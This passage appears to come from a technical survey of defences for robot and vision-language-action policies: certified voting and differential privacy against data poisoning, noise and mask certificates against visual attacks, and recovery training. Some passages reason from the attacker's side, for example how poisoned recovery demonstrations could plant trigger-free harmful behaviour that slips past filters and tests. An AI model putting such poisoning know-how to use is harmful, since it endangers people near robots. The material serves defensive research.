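For attacks within a given budget, an action certificate guarantees that the policy's action for a single observation stays the same, while a return certificate guarantees that the return over a whole episode stays above some number. For poisoning, the budget is usually the number of trajectories the attacker may add, remove or replace. For perturbation attacks, it is the size of the changes to the observations. One budget can't be converted into the other, so a policy certified against ten poisoned demonstrations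 may still fail when a sticker in the scene changes its observations.

In a deterministic environment, if every action in an episode is certified to stay the same under *K* poisoned trajectories, the whole episode stays the same too. The episode's certified limit is therefore that of its least secure step. Beyond that limit, one changed action can take the robot to states that the original episode never reached, where the certificates from the original path don't apply.

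### Fifty policies and a vote

The method of Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, limits the number of policies that a poisoned trajectory can affect. It has three steps:

1. A hash function assigns each training trajectory to one of, say, 50 groups, using only the content of that trajectory.
2. The defender trains a separate policy on each group.
3. At run time, all 50 policies vote on the next action. The action with the most votes wins, and ties go to whichever action comes first in a fixed order.

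Adding or removing a trajectory changes one group and therefore one policy. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the old and new versions may belong to different groups. The proof holds however an affected policy votes.

Suppose 30 policies vote for one action, 18 for another, and two for something else. Each change can move one vote from the leader to the runner-up, which shrinks the margin by two.

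| Changes to the data | Leader | Runner-up | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 18 | Leader |
| 5 | 25 | 23 | Leader |
| 6 | 24 | 24 | Whichever comes first in the order |
| 7 | 23 | 25 | Runner-up |

The vote therefore tolerates six changes if the leading action comes first in the order, and five otherwise. Six changes could be six added trajectories or three replaced ones. Even a unanimous vote of 50 policies tolerates at most 25 changes.

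Unlike most defences against backdoors, this certificate applies to any observation, including one that contains a trigger, and requires no clean data. A robot can therefore compute it for whatever its camera currently shows. If the defender's dataset differs from a clean one by at most five changes, a 30–18 vote has the same winner on both.

COPA would be difficult to apply to the poisoned SmolVLA, though. Three added episodes could affect at most three of 50 policies, but each policy would learn from only six or seven demonstrations. COPA also requires discrete actions, and 50 policies that output continuous joint positions would almost never agree exactly. The certificate guarantees that an action is stable, but the action may still be bad.

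### Voting over several steps

The policies may be divided at the moments that matter most, so Wu and colleagues also tested votes that cover several steps. With a fixed window, the robot adds up the votes from the last *W* steps. A poisoned policy can change all *W* of its votes, which shifts the margin by up to 2*W*. To certify the result, the defender works out how far each policy could shift the margin, sorts the policies from largest possible shift to smallest, and counts how many the attacker can corrupt before the winner might change.

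Suppose the votes were 35 to 15 at each of the last three steps and are 26 to 24 now. The current vote alone tolerates at most one poisoned policy. Over all four steps, the total is 131 to 69, a margin of 62. Each poisoned policy can shift that margin by at most eight, so the decision tolerates at least seven of them.

A fixed window can also delay an urgent action. Suppose a car adds up the votes of 50 policies over the last four steps. If the vote was 35 to 15 for driving on at each of the first three steps, and all 50 policies now vote to brake, the car keeps going because the totals are 105 for driving on and 95 for braking.

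The third voting rule chooses, at each step, the window length with the largest average margin per step. In the first example, it uses all four steps, which have an average margin of 15.5, compared with 2 for the current step. In the braking example, it uses only the current step, with a margin of 50, and the car brakes. But an attacker can now either overturn the vote within the chosen window or make the rule choose a different window in which another action wins, so the certificate must be based on whichever takes fewer changes. Wu and colleagues prove that their thresholds for one-step and fixed-window votes are tight, meaning that in some cases one more change alters the action. The threshold for the dynamic window is valid but may be lower than necessary.

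The tests of all three rules used 50 groups and covered two Atari games, Freeway and Breakout, and a driving simulator, Highway. Freeway had the largest certified poisoning sizes, followed by Highway and then Breakout. Voting over windows of several steps helped on Freeway, where the right action rarely changes from one step to the next. On Highway and Breakout, the one-step vote was often better.

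To bound the return for a given budget, COPA works out which actions an attacker could cause at each state, follows every one, and takes the lowest return it finds. In the 30–18 example, a budget of seven makes the runner-up possible, so COPA follows both branches. The search needs a deterministic environment with a known starting state, and the computation grows quickly, since two possible actions at each of 20 steps already give about a million paths.

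### Adding noise during training

Differential privacy is another way to limit the effect of a few trajectories. It was developed so that nobody could tell from a trained model whether a particular record was in the training data. The training algorithm adds calibrated noise to each parameter update, so a small change to the data has only a small effect on the distribution of models that training might produce. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) turn this property into certificates in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

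Let *M* be the randomised training algorithm, *D* the clean dataset and *D*′ any version with at most *r* changes. Differential privacy guarantees that for every set *S* of policies,

$$\Pr[M(D') \in S] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr[M(D) \in S] + \delta$$

The same inequality holds with *D* and *D*′ swapped. For a fixed level of noise, ε grows with *r*. If returns lie between 0 and *b*, and *J* is the expected return after clean training, the expected return after poisoned training is at least

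$$e^{-\epsilon}(J - b\delta)$$

Ignoring the small δ term, the bound falls to half the clean return when ε reaches ln 2, or about 0.69. (The published results mostly use a related version of differential privacy that tracks the effect of the noise more closely.)

To certify a single action, the defender trains 50 policies with independent noise and compares their votes. Poisoning can multiply or divide each action's share of the vote by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, again ignoring δ. If one action has 80% of the vote and the next has 10%, the first stays ahead as long as ε is below half of ln 8, or about 1.04. In practice the margin has to be larger, because 50 policies give only an estimate of the shares.

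A transition-level guarantee is stated in terms of the number of individual steps an attacker edits in the stored dataset, while a trajectory-level guarantee is stated in whole trajectories. The latter suits an attacker who interferes during data collection, since one altered action changes the rest of the trajectory. The table compares results for deep Q-learning at noise levels where the clean returns are close to COPA's. COPA uses its one-step vote, and the certified sizes are averages over the steps of an episode.

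| Game and method | Clean return | Certified transitions | Certified trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, no noise | 20.1 | none | none |
| Freeway, COPA | 16.4 | not covered | 10.1 |
| Freeway, differential privacy | 16.6 | 145.5 | 58.7 |
| Breakout, no noise | 385.4 | none | none |
| Breakout, COPA | 325.7 | not covered | 6.6 |
| Breakout, differential privacy | 320.8 | 7.9 | 7.6 |

Differential privacy did far better than COPA on Freeway but only slightly better on Breakout. Both methods reduced the clean return by about 15% to 20%. The comparison is inexact because COPA counts a replaced trajectory as two changes, while Liu and colleagues count it as one.

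The Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories with about 2,000 transitions each, so 58.7 trajectories contain about 120,000 transitions. The trajectory-level guarantee therefore covers many more altered steps than the transition-level one, but only if those steps are concentrated in a few trajectories. An attacker who edits one step in each of 100 trajectories exceeds the trajectory-level budget but stays within the transition-level one.

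The gap is much larger for return certificates. Liu and colleagues report that their method keeps the loss in return on Freeway below 50% with up to 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. This ratio of about 900 should be treated with caution, partly because COPA's percentage presumably comes from a much larger dataset. In a dataset of 976 trajectories, 0.008% is less than a tenth of one trajectory. COPA's search also covers only one deterministic episode, which its computational demands limited to 400 of Freeway's usual 2,000 steps, while differential privacy bounds the expected return over full episodes and also works with randomness and continuous actions. On the continuous-action HalfCheetah task, the noise added for differential privacy lowered the clean return from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5.

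The expected return here averages over the randomness of training as well as the environment, so a developer who trains 50 policies and installs one has no guarantee for that policy. The statistical estimate also treats the 500 test episodes as independent, although each policy produced ten of them.

Both certificates on return apply to episodes in a clean environment, so they do not cover what a backdoored policy does once its trigger appears. The average-case bounds for imitation objectives have the same limitation. The action certificate is more useful for triggers because the robot can compute it on the triggered observation.

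### A noise budget for the whole episode

A defender can counter altered observations by adding noise at run time. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) builds on policy smoothing, in which the robot adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every observation before the policy receives it. This noise can mask the attacker's changes.

For an image classifier, the usual proof of robustness compares two distributions of noisy images, one centred on the clean image and one on the attacked image. The attack is a fixed shift, so both distributions have the same shape. This argument fails when an attacker can react during an episode. He can wait until the noise at one step pushes the robot towards a mistake, then concentrate his changes on the next step to make the mistake worse. His later changes then depend on the earlier noise, so the distribution of attacked episodes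 is no longer a shifted copy of the clean one.

The repair is to limit the attacker's total effort over the episode:

$$\sqrt{\sum_{t} \lVert \delta_t \rVert_2^2} \;\le\; \tau$$

where $\delta_t$ is the change to the observation at step *t*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives an intuition for why this works. A change $\delta_t$ under Gaussian noise adds $\lVert\delta_t\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$ to the divergence between attacked and clean episodes. Whatever the attacker reacts to, the total cannot exceed $\tau^2/(2\sigma^2)$, the same as for a single fixed shift of size τ. The actual proof uses an adaptive version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result about the best possible test between two distributions, to reach a sharper conclusion. If the smoothed policy earns a return of at least *C* with probability *p* when nobody attacks, then under any attack within the budget that probability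 is at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\tau}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a task with a return of 1 or 0, *p* is simply the success rate. A smoothed policy that succeeds 95% of the time keeps a guaranteed 74% if τ equals σ, but only 36% if τ is twice σ.

Unlike COPA's search, this directly covers the return of a whole episode against an attacker who adapts. However, the budget is small. If τ equals σ and the attacker spreads his effort evenly over 400 steps, he can change each observation by only σ/20. A visible patch far exceeds this budget. With colour values from 0 to 1, changing a 38 by 38 pixel square by half the brightness range in all three colours has a size of about 33. Covering that change would take so much noise that the camera image would be useless.

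CROP, an earlier method whose tree search inspired COPA's, also smooths policies. It includes a proof that the expected return of a smoothed policy can change only gradually as the observations change. For returns between *A* and *B*, the expected return stays above a target ξ as long as the total change is at most

$$\frac{\sigma\,(J - \xi)}{(B - A)\sqrt{2/\pi}}$$

With returns between 0 and 500, an expected return *J* of 450 and a target of 300, this bound allows a total change of 0.38σ. Wang and colleagues derive a less conservative bound from the same result, and it allows 1.03σ here.

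CAMP leaves the smoothing at run time unchanged and trains a policy that performs better under it. Earlier methods only trained on noisy observations. CAMP also increases the gap between the estimated values of the best and second-best actions under noise, so that noise or an attack is less likely to reverse their order. Doing this during ordinary value learning made the estimates too high, so a second network learns the values normally and the main network imitates its choice of action. CAMP certified up to twice the expected return of the methods it was compared with. It works only with discrete actions and deep Q-learning.

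### When the protected policy is too poor to use

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, shows how much smoothing can reduce performance even without an attacker. Four simulated agents had to reach their goals on an 8-by-8 grid without blocking each other, and each observed only a small area around itself. Ordinary policies succeeded about 95% of the time. Adding smoothing noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered the success rate to about 65% for every policy tested.

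The certificate gave little protection in return. For the best-performing policy, the smoothed action was provably stable against changes of size 0.141 on average. Each observation has 75 entries, and one of the attacks Ahmed tested could change every entry by 0.2, a total size of up to 1.73, or about twelve times the certified radius. More noise could certify larger changes but would presumably reduce success further. More samples alone would not help enough. With the 500 per observation used here, the largest radius the method can certify is about 0.22, and extra samples raise that limit very slowly.

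A larger certified radius also didn't mean a better policy. One training method reached an average radius of 0.207, the highest in the study and close to the ceiling. The policy's actions were stable but often wrong, and it succeeded only 57.5% of the time without smoothing or an attack. Ahmed decided to deploy an unsmoothed policy trained against simulated attacks. The certificate does not apply to the deployed policy, and Ahmed treats it only as a check on how smooth the policy is.

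These results come from one small grid world with binary observations, and other policies may tolerate noise better. For instance, differential privacy and COPA lost much less on Freeway and Breakout, though they defend against a different attack.

### Covering the patch instead of adding noise

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) certifies VLA models against a more realistic visual attack. The attacker may put anything inside one connected region of each camera image, as long as the region fits into a square of a stated size, and may move the region between decisions. The defender prepares a set of masks so that at least one completely covers the region, wherever it lies.

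The defender does not know which mask covers the patch, so CertVLA uses them in pairs:

1. It hides part of the image with one mask and lets the policy predict an action chunk.
2. It keeps that mask, adds each of the masks in turn as a second one, and predicts again.
3. If every second prediction is close enough to the first, the robot executes the first. Otherwise CertVLA tries another first mask.

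One of the second masks must cover the patch, so the policy's prediction with that mask is the same as it would be without an attack. The executed chunk is close to that prediction and therefore certified. If no first mask passes, the robot still executes the most consistent candidate, but the episode loses its certificate.

For each pair of masks, CertVLA measures how much the predictions differ in clean episodes and scales the tolerance to match. A policy that behaves erratically when part of its view is missing will therefore have a loose certificate.

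The table gives average results over four LIBERO suites. A certified success is an episode in which the robot completed the task and every decision passed the check.

| Policy | Patch: success | Patch: certified success | Object texture: success | Object texture: certified success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
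| π0 | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
| π0.5 | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

On a real robot arm running π0.5, an adversarial patch reduced the success rate from nine in ten trials to four in ten. CertVLA raised it to six in ten, and three of those six successes were certified.

The certified rates in simulation are surprisingly high. Lu and colleagues set the overall tolerance at about the median score of clean calibration episodes, so roughly half of comparable clean episodes should fail the check. Yet on average 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's patched episodes passed and succeeded. The calibration episodes may have differed from the test episodes, or many calibration scores may have been tied. The proof about the patch holds for any tolerance, but this discrepancy makes the rates hard to predict for a new robot.

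Protecting every decision does not guarantee that the task succeeds. CertVLA compares each chunk with a clean prediction from the arm's current position, which may differ from where the arm would have been without the attack. If the attacker always pushed in the same direction, small deviations within the tolerance could add up, as in the earlier drift example. A good policy would correct some of this drift, but the certificate does not require it to. Lu and colleagues therefore add the condition that every episode whose actions stay within tolerance of the clean masked predictions must succeed, so certification then implies success almost by definition.

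The condition is an assumption about the policy and the task. A single episode that passed every check and still failed would disprove it for that task. The main results cannot test the condition, because the certified rate counts only successes and so does not distinguish such an episode from an uncertified failure.

The size limit may also be hard to enforce, because the patch grows in the image as a wrist camera moves towards the patched object, doubling in width when the distance halves. In Lu and colleagues' tests, larger certified patches lowered both success and certified success. The number of predictions is another obstacle. With 64 masks, one of the settings they tried, the method needs 66 predictions even when the first mask passes immediately. At the 321 milliseconds per prediction measured for the optimised OpenVLA, running them one after another would take 21 seconds, so the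 robot would need a great deal of parallel hardware or a faster policy.

The proof does not require a clean policy. It should therefore also cover a backdoor triggered by a small visible object, because one of the masks hides the object. Lu and colleagues did not test this. No mask would affect a trigger word in the instruction.

### Bounding a set of possible actions

Defenses based on masks or noise compare predictions for a limited number of inputs. Set-based verification instead computes a region that contains the outputs for every input in a given set. For example, if the input is a single number between 0.9 and 1.1 and a network layer multiplies it by 3, the output lies between 2.7 and 3.3. Over many layers, the computed region grows far beyond the true range of outputs, so it soon becomes useless for a large vision model.

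Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Reachable-Action Verification of Visuomotor Policies via Set-Based Training*, avoid most of this growth by leaving the vision encoder out. They keep the encoder fixed and pass its output through a bottleneck of 32 numbers. They then measure how far small camera movements typically shift those numbers, compute a region containing all the resulting action chunks, and train the policy to keep that region small.

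Their final guarantee is statistical. For each of 200 starting positions, they drew one random camera movement of up to 1 degree and 1 mm along each axis, and recorded the largest change in any predicted motion command over 16 stored moments. As in STAC's calibration, the bound is a high-ranking value, here the second largest of the 200, and a new case drawn in the same way falls within it with at least 99% probability. On a LIBERO task of putting a bowl in a drawer, the median bound over three training runs was 0.111 in the policy's action units, compared with 0.191 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.138 after training against the worst changes an attack could find. The policy still succeeded in at least 85% of episodes.

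This adds a bound on continuous actions that requires no extra predictions or noise while the robot works. It is not a certificate against an attacker, because the camera movements are random and an attacker would choose the worst one. It also covers only changes to individual action chunks at stored moments, so it does not bound the return. Huang and colleagues point out that a stronger guarantee would need a proof that every permitted camera movement keeps the 32 numbers inside the set they verify. That proof would still cover only the policy's response at each moment, and a return certificate would also need a model of how the robot and its surroundings react.

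## Training policies to recover from deviations

A certificate limits how far an attack can push a policy off course, and recovery training teaches the policy to get back. Ordinary demonstrations rarely show such recoveries, because operators mostly record clean, successful attempts. In a 1% sample of DROID, a widely used robot dataset, *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found a return to an earlier, familiar state in only 3.68% of episodes.

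### Why small errors compound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard account of compounding errors. Each step has a cost between 0 and 1, so an episode of *T* steps costs at most *T*. Let *e* be the probability that a behaviour-cloned policy π picks a different action from the expert's in a state that the expert visits. If *C* is the expected total cost and $\pi_E$ the expert, then

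$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + T^2 e$$

The bound grows with the square of $T$ because one mistake can add cost at every later step. At any step, the policy has a chance of about $e$ of making its first mistake. That mistake may lead to a state that no demonstration covered, and the policy may then incur the maximum cost of 1 at every remaining step. On average half the episode remains, so the expected extra cost is about $eT^2/2$, which is within the bound.

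The bound improves if *e* is instead the error rate in the states that the learned policy itself visits. Suppose also that the expert could take over after any single wrong action and finish the task at an extra cost of at most *u*. Then

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + uTe$$

For *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 200, leaving out constants such as *u*,

$$T^2 e = 40, \qquad Te = 0.2$$

If undoing a mistake takes the expert ten steps, *u* is 10 and the second figure becomes 2. If nobody can undo the mistake, as when the robot drops a glass, *u* can be as large as *T* and the advantage disappears.

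The larger figure is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. Ross and colleagues describe a predictor that learns to predict each item in a sequence from the correct previous item, but then has to predict from its own previous output. With the same *e* and *T*, their formula gives about 18 mistakes on average.

Both bounds count an action as either right or wrong, which suits a game controller better than a robot arm, whose commands never match the expert's exactly. The worst case is more severe with continuous actions. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) starts from a recent proof that errors can grow exponentially with episode length, even when the expert's behaviour is stable. A deviation that grows by 5% per step is about 17,000 times larger after 200 steps.

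### Sources of recovery data

Besides RaC, which records human corrections, the main methods are DAgger (Ross and colleagues), DART (Laskey, Lee and colleagues, 2017) and CCIL (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

| Method | Source of recovery data | What it requires | What it assumes about the disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | An expert labels the states that the learner reaches | An expert on call for many rounds, and a robot that can make mistakes safely | It resembles the learner's own errors |
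| DART | Random noise disturbs the robot during demonstrations | A person who can correct for the noise without demonstrating worse | It resembles random errors in the actions, of about the expected size |
| CCIL | A learned dynamics model generates corrective actions | Demonstrations only, and dynamics that change smoothly in places | It leaves the robot close to a demonstrated state |
| RaC | A person takes over when the policy is about to fail | Trained operators and several rounds of trial runs | The robot can still return to a familiar earlier state |

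DAgger (dataset aggregation) first trains a policy on expert demonstrations. It then runs that policy, has the expert label each state the policy reached with the correct action, adds these labeled states to the dataset and retrains. The linear bound applies after a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, which could mean hundreds of rounds for a 200-step task. The bound also has an additive constant that could easily exceed the 0.2 in the example.

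Running a partly trained policy can be dangerous. On a simulated humanoid, Laskey and colleagues found that the policies DAgger ran during training earned over 80% less reward than the supervisor. With DART, the supervisor stayed in control and its reward fell by only 5%.

DART adds random noise to the supervisor's commands, so the robot drifts and the supervisor has to bring it back. After some initial demonstrations, it trains a policy, measures how far the policy's actions differ from the supervisor's, and shapes the noise to match. Four people used it to teach a Toyota robot to push clutter aside and reach a mustard bottle. Each gave 10 ordinary demonstrations and then 30 more with each method. The robot found the bottle and cleared a path to it in 79% of trials with DART and 49% with behaviour cloning. Doubling the target noise level lowered DART's success rate to 72%, perhaps because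 the noise made it harder for people to demonstrate well. DART's theory assumes that the noise does not affect the supervisor.

CCIL needs no extra human effort. Suppose a demonstration has the arm at 10 cm with a command that moves it 2 cm to the right. CCIL adds an artificial example with the arm at 8 cm and the same command, which would bring it to the demonstrated position. In general, it solves

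$$s' + \hat{f}(s', a) = s^*$$

for a nearby state $s'$, where $s^*$ is a demonstrated state, *a* the action and $\hat{f}$ the model's prediction of how the state will change. If the model's error at the demonstration is ε, its error at the artificial state is at most

$$\varepsilon + (K_1 + K_2)\,\lVert s' - s^* \rVert$$

where $K_1$ and $K_2$ limit how quickly the true and the learned dynamics vary with the state. CCIL therefore discards examples that lie too far from a demonstration. Contact breaks the assumption of smoothness, since a millimetre can decide whether a gripper touches a cup.

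Ke and colleagues tested CCIL on 14 simulated tasks, most of them with random noise in the sensors and actions, and it did best on ten. On a walking task, it raised the average score from 1,923 to 3,538. But on a simulated four-legged robot, adding noise to the training data scored 3,777 against CCIL's 3,338. Ke and colleagues left camera images and real robots to future work. Sun and Song (2025) adapted CCIL to images in *Latent Policy Barrier*, with mixed results. On a simulated tool-hanging task, the adapted version lowered success from 27% to 14%.

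In RaC, an operator watches the policy and takes over when failure looks imminent. The operator returns the robot to a familiar state and then completes the current subtask. The episode ends there so that the data doesn't include later subtasks that started from a state the operator helped create. Going back undoes some progress, but it usually takes less precision than finishing the subtask from an awkward position. If each attempt succeeds independently half the time, a robot that can retry twice succeeds 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the time.

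Trained with RaC on five hours of data, Hu, Wu and colleagues' two-armed robot hung up a shirt in 78.3% of 60 trials. An earlier system reached 75% on a similar task with about 89 hours of data. RaC also outperformed HG-DAgger, a variant of DAgger in which people intervene but mostly move the task forward instead of going back. RaC policies that recovered more often also succeeded more often, but these policies came from successive rounds of training, during which other skills were also improving.

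Recovery is now a separate research topic for VLA models. *Failing Forward* (2026) observes that models trained only on successes often fail to recover. *CARE* (2026) points out that most benchmarks measure recovery poorly because they start from predefined initial states, and it adds a benchmark in which two-armed robots have to correct themselves partway through a task. *Learning Actionable Manipulation Recovery via Counterfactual Failure Synthesis* (2026) trains a vision-language model on synthetic failures and converts its written corrections into simple arm movements on a real robot. *Recova* (2026) uses human recovery demonstrations to train a recovery policy separate from the task policy.

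### Steering back towards familiar states

Recovery data can make a policy less precise, because it shows actions that an expert would normally avoid. Sun and Song's Latent Policy Barrier avoids this conflict by using imperfect data only to learn what actions do:

1. Train a diffusion policy on expert demonstrations alone.
2. Run versions of the policy saved during training and record every attempt, including failures.
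3. Train a dynamics model on the demonstrations and these attempts. From the current image features and a planned action chunk, it predicts the features of a future image.
4. During deployment, compare the current features *z* with the nearest ones in the expert data, $z^{NN}$, by computing $\delta(z) = \lVert z - z^{NN}\rVert^2$.
5. If δ is below a threshold, execute the policy's chunk as usual. If it is above, adjust the chunk while the policy generates it, so that the predicted future features move closer to a demonstrated state.

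The adjustment applies only late in the diffusion process, for instance during the last 10 of 100 denoising steps, when the chunk already resembles a sensible movement. It uses the gradient of δ to determine the direction in which to change the actions. No person has to label or correct the recorded attempts.

Sun and Song tested this in simulation with a fifth of the usual number of demonstrations, except on the LIBERO tasks, where they used all 50 per task. The table gives success rates, and its middle columns show the results of training the policy directly on its own attempts.

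| Task | Expert data only | Plus all attempts | Plus successful attempts | Latent Policy Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 56% | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Transport | 68% | 60% | 79% | 85% |
| Tool Hang | 27% | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| Push-T | 51% | 47% | 59% | 65% |
| LIBERO, ten long tasks | 65% | 50% | 71% | 75% |

Training on all attempts lowered success on every task, which supports keeping the two kinds of data separate. Retraining on the successful attempts is simpler and gives much of the improvement, but it requires someone to identify them. On Tool Hang, the method's advantage shrank as the number of demonstrations approached the full set.

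On a real robot that had to loop a belt around two pulleys, success rose from 22 of 40 trials (55%) to 30 of 40 (75%). In another test, the robot had to put a cup on a saucer but sometimes started with its wrist camera facing away from both. Under the original policy, the robot kept moving the wrong way until a joint reached its limit. With steering, it tilted the camera down until the objects came into view, then completed the task.

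Sun and Song describe the method as a correction for short, local deviations. It needs a separate dynamics model for each task, and it can't run without the expert data, so someone who downloads only a policy's weights can't use it.

### How long should a chunk be?

With a chunked policy, recovery can begin only when the policy takes a new image, which suggests that shorter chunks are safer. Zhang and colleagues show that chunks can also prevent deviations from growing. Their result applies to robots that are stable without feedback from the policy. Run such a robot twice with slightly different starting states *x* and commands *u*, and the gap between the runs satisfies

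$$\lVert x_t - x'_t\rVert \le K\rho^{\,t-1}\lVert x_1 - x'_1\rVert + K\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\lVert u_k - u'_k\rVert$$

with ρ below 1. For example, if *K* = 1 and ρ = 0.9, an initial gap of 10 cm shrinks to 0.7 cm after 25 steps, and command errors of 1 mm per step never add up to more than 1 cm.

A learned policy can spoil this stability if it responds slightly wrongly to every new state and so amplifies the error it should correct. During a chunk of actions the commands are fixed, so the robot's own stability shrinks the error before the policy responds again. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for long enough chunks, the total deviation from the expert is at most a constant times the policy's error on the expert's data, however long the episode lasts. The required chunk length grows only logarithmically with the system's constants, and making chunks longer than that helps little.

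This works only if the robot executes the chunk. In a simulated tool-hanging task, executing slightly more actions per chunk greatly improved success, while training the policy to predict further ahead had a small effect. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running body that isn't stable in this sense, simple chunking performed very badly.

An arm usually gets its stability from a low-level controller that pulls it towards the commanded position. We can infer two limits from this. First, the controller pulls the arm back if someone pushes it, but it can't do the same for a cup, so the policy can't respond to a moved object until it takes a new image. Second, the theorem doesn't cover step-wise deltas, where each command adds to the previous target. In that case, $x_{t+1} = x_t + u_t$ and ρ is 1, so old errors never fade, as in the earlier drift example.

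For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing noisy demonstrations with clean ones. The dataset has to record the action the expert intended, without the noise, because training on the noisy actions was catastrophic. Under their assumptions, which include smooth dynamics, the deviation then grows at most in proportion to *T*. The method needs only one round of data collection, and in simulation it did about as well as DAgger and DART.

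Zhang and colleagues also found that equal noise in every direction works, whereas Laskey and colleagues found that it produced unsafe policies. The amount of noise may explain the difference. Laskey and colleagues used a standard deviation of 1 for every command, while even the strong setting that Zhang and colleagues describe changed each command by only about 0.4. Zhang and colleagues also mixed noisy and clean demonstrations, which may have helped.

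The chunking theorem assumes that nothing disturbs the robot from outside, so it leaves out the cost of lost feedback. If something moves just after the policy takes an image, the robot executes *s* more steps before the next image and then waits *d* steps for the new prediction. At *f* steps per second, the longest delay is

$$\frac{s + d}{f}$$

With *f* = 50 and the 16 steps that OpenVLA needs per prediction, the delay is 0.82 seconds for *s* = 25 and 1.32 seconds for *s* = 50. An object sliding at 10 cm a second moves about 8 cm and 13 cm in those times. The theory and the delay are both reasons to use the shortest chunk that keeps the robot stable. The RaC policy predicted one second of motion and replanned after half a second.

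### Pushes, attackers and triggers

The evidence for recovery training comes from tests with random noise, unfamiliar starting positions and the policies' own mistakes. When Sun and Song added random noise to each action with a probability of up to 40%, Latent Policy Barrier had the highest success rate at every noise level. Ke and colleagues' simulations with noisy sensors and actions provide similar evidence. None of the experiments described above included an attacker, so the rest of this section is inference.

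Recovery training probably helps against a brief attack, because once the altered image is gone, the robot has accurate observations and only has to recover from an awkward position, as it would after a push. A lasting attack keeps causing new mistakes. If it causes a wrong action at half of the steps, *e* in the linear bound rises from 0.001 to 0.5, *Te* is 100, and the robot can't recover from one mistake before it makes another. Retrying doesn't help much either, because a patch that spoils the first attempt will probably spoil later ones.

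An attacker can also push the robot further off course than random noise does. In the earlier drift example, a constant bias moved the arm about seven times as far off course as independent errors of the same size. Demonstrations with random noise of that size would almost never show how to recover from so far away, especially since the demonstrator keeps correcting along the way. This is one reason to train against a learned adversary instead of random noise.

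Recovery also depends on observations that reveal the deviation. If an altered image shows the target in the wrong place, even a policy that recovers well will steer there. Latent Policy Barrier has the same weakness because it computes δ from the camera image. An attacker who knows the encoder could try to keep the altered image close to a demonstrated one.

A backdoored policy can learn to recover from a push and still follow its trigger. The recovery data pairs observations after a push with actions that lead back to the task, while the poisoned data pairs observations containing the trigger with the attacker's action. A large policy can learn both responses because the trigger distinguishes the two cases. Recovery data without the trigger does not train the policy to stop taking the attacker's action, so the poisoned SmolVLA arm would probably still freeze when the trigger appears, even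 after learning to recover from bumps. It might also return to the frozen position if someone pushed it away.

Corrections recorded while the trigger is present would be more useful. If a robot fails because of a trigger and an operator takes over, the new data pairs the trigger with correct actions and contradicts the poisoned demonstrations. DAgger would have the same effect if the trigger appeared in one of its trial runs. Random noise won't produce a particular word or object, so DART is much less likely to expose this kind of backdoor. None of these studies measured how many such corrections it would take to remove a backdoor.

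### When the recovery data is poisoned

Recovery data is a small part of most datasets, so a few bad episodes can make up a large share of it. In a dataset of 10,000 episodes with DROID's rate of recoveries, about 368 would contain one. Adding 40 episodes with poisoned recoveries would affect only 0.4% of all episodes but 10% of those that teach the policy how to recover. The harmful behaviour would also need no special trigger, because being off course could itself activate it. A bump might be enough to cause this, and the result would look like an ordinary accident. Tests that start from standard positions and go well would miss the behaviour.

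Recovery demonstrations are also harder to screen. Genuine recoveries move backwards, undo progress and differ from one another, so a filter that compares demonstrations would flag many of them. Relaxing the filter to keep them also lets more poisoned demonstrations through. Robust training objectives can likewise discard rare but correct actions.

Some of these methods could also spread poison that is already in the demonstrations. CCIL generates corrective examples around every demonstrated state, so it would teach the policy to return to the attacker's path as well as the expert's. In Latent Policy Barrier, a poisoned demonstration makes the triggered state count as familiar, so δ stays low and the method does not steer the policy. RaC adds episodes that the policy completed without help to the next round of training, and those episodes could include a harmful action even though they ended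 in success.

A defender can limit these risks by recording who supplied each correction and by testing policies from deliberately disturbed states. *Recova*'s separate recovery policy might also help, because a defender could retrain it or switch it off without changing the policy that performs the task.

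## Training against an adversary that acts throughout an episode

Adversarial training exposes a policy to attacks chosen to make it fail, rather than to random noise. The methods in which the adversary plans over a whole episode come from reinforcement learning, where the return measures how much harm an attack does. The adversarial training tested so far on VLA models mostly hardens the vision encoder against attacks on individual images.

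### What the adversary may change

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, formalised the problem as a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. At each step, the world is in a true state *s*. The adversary ν picks a false state from a permitted set $B(s)$ and shows it to the policy, which chooses an action. The world then responds to that action from the true state. The defender wants the policy with the best return against its own worst adversary:

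$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu:\,\nu(s)\in B(s)}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

In most of the experiments, $B(s)$ contains every observation in which no single reading is off by more than a budget ε.

For a fixed policy, finding the most damaging adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the sign of the reward reversed. Finding the best policy is harder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that sometimes no memoryless policy is best in every state. In a three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attack earns nothing under attack, while a policy that acts at random still earns some reward because it ignores the observations.

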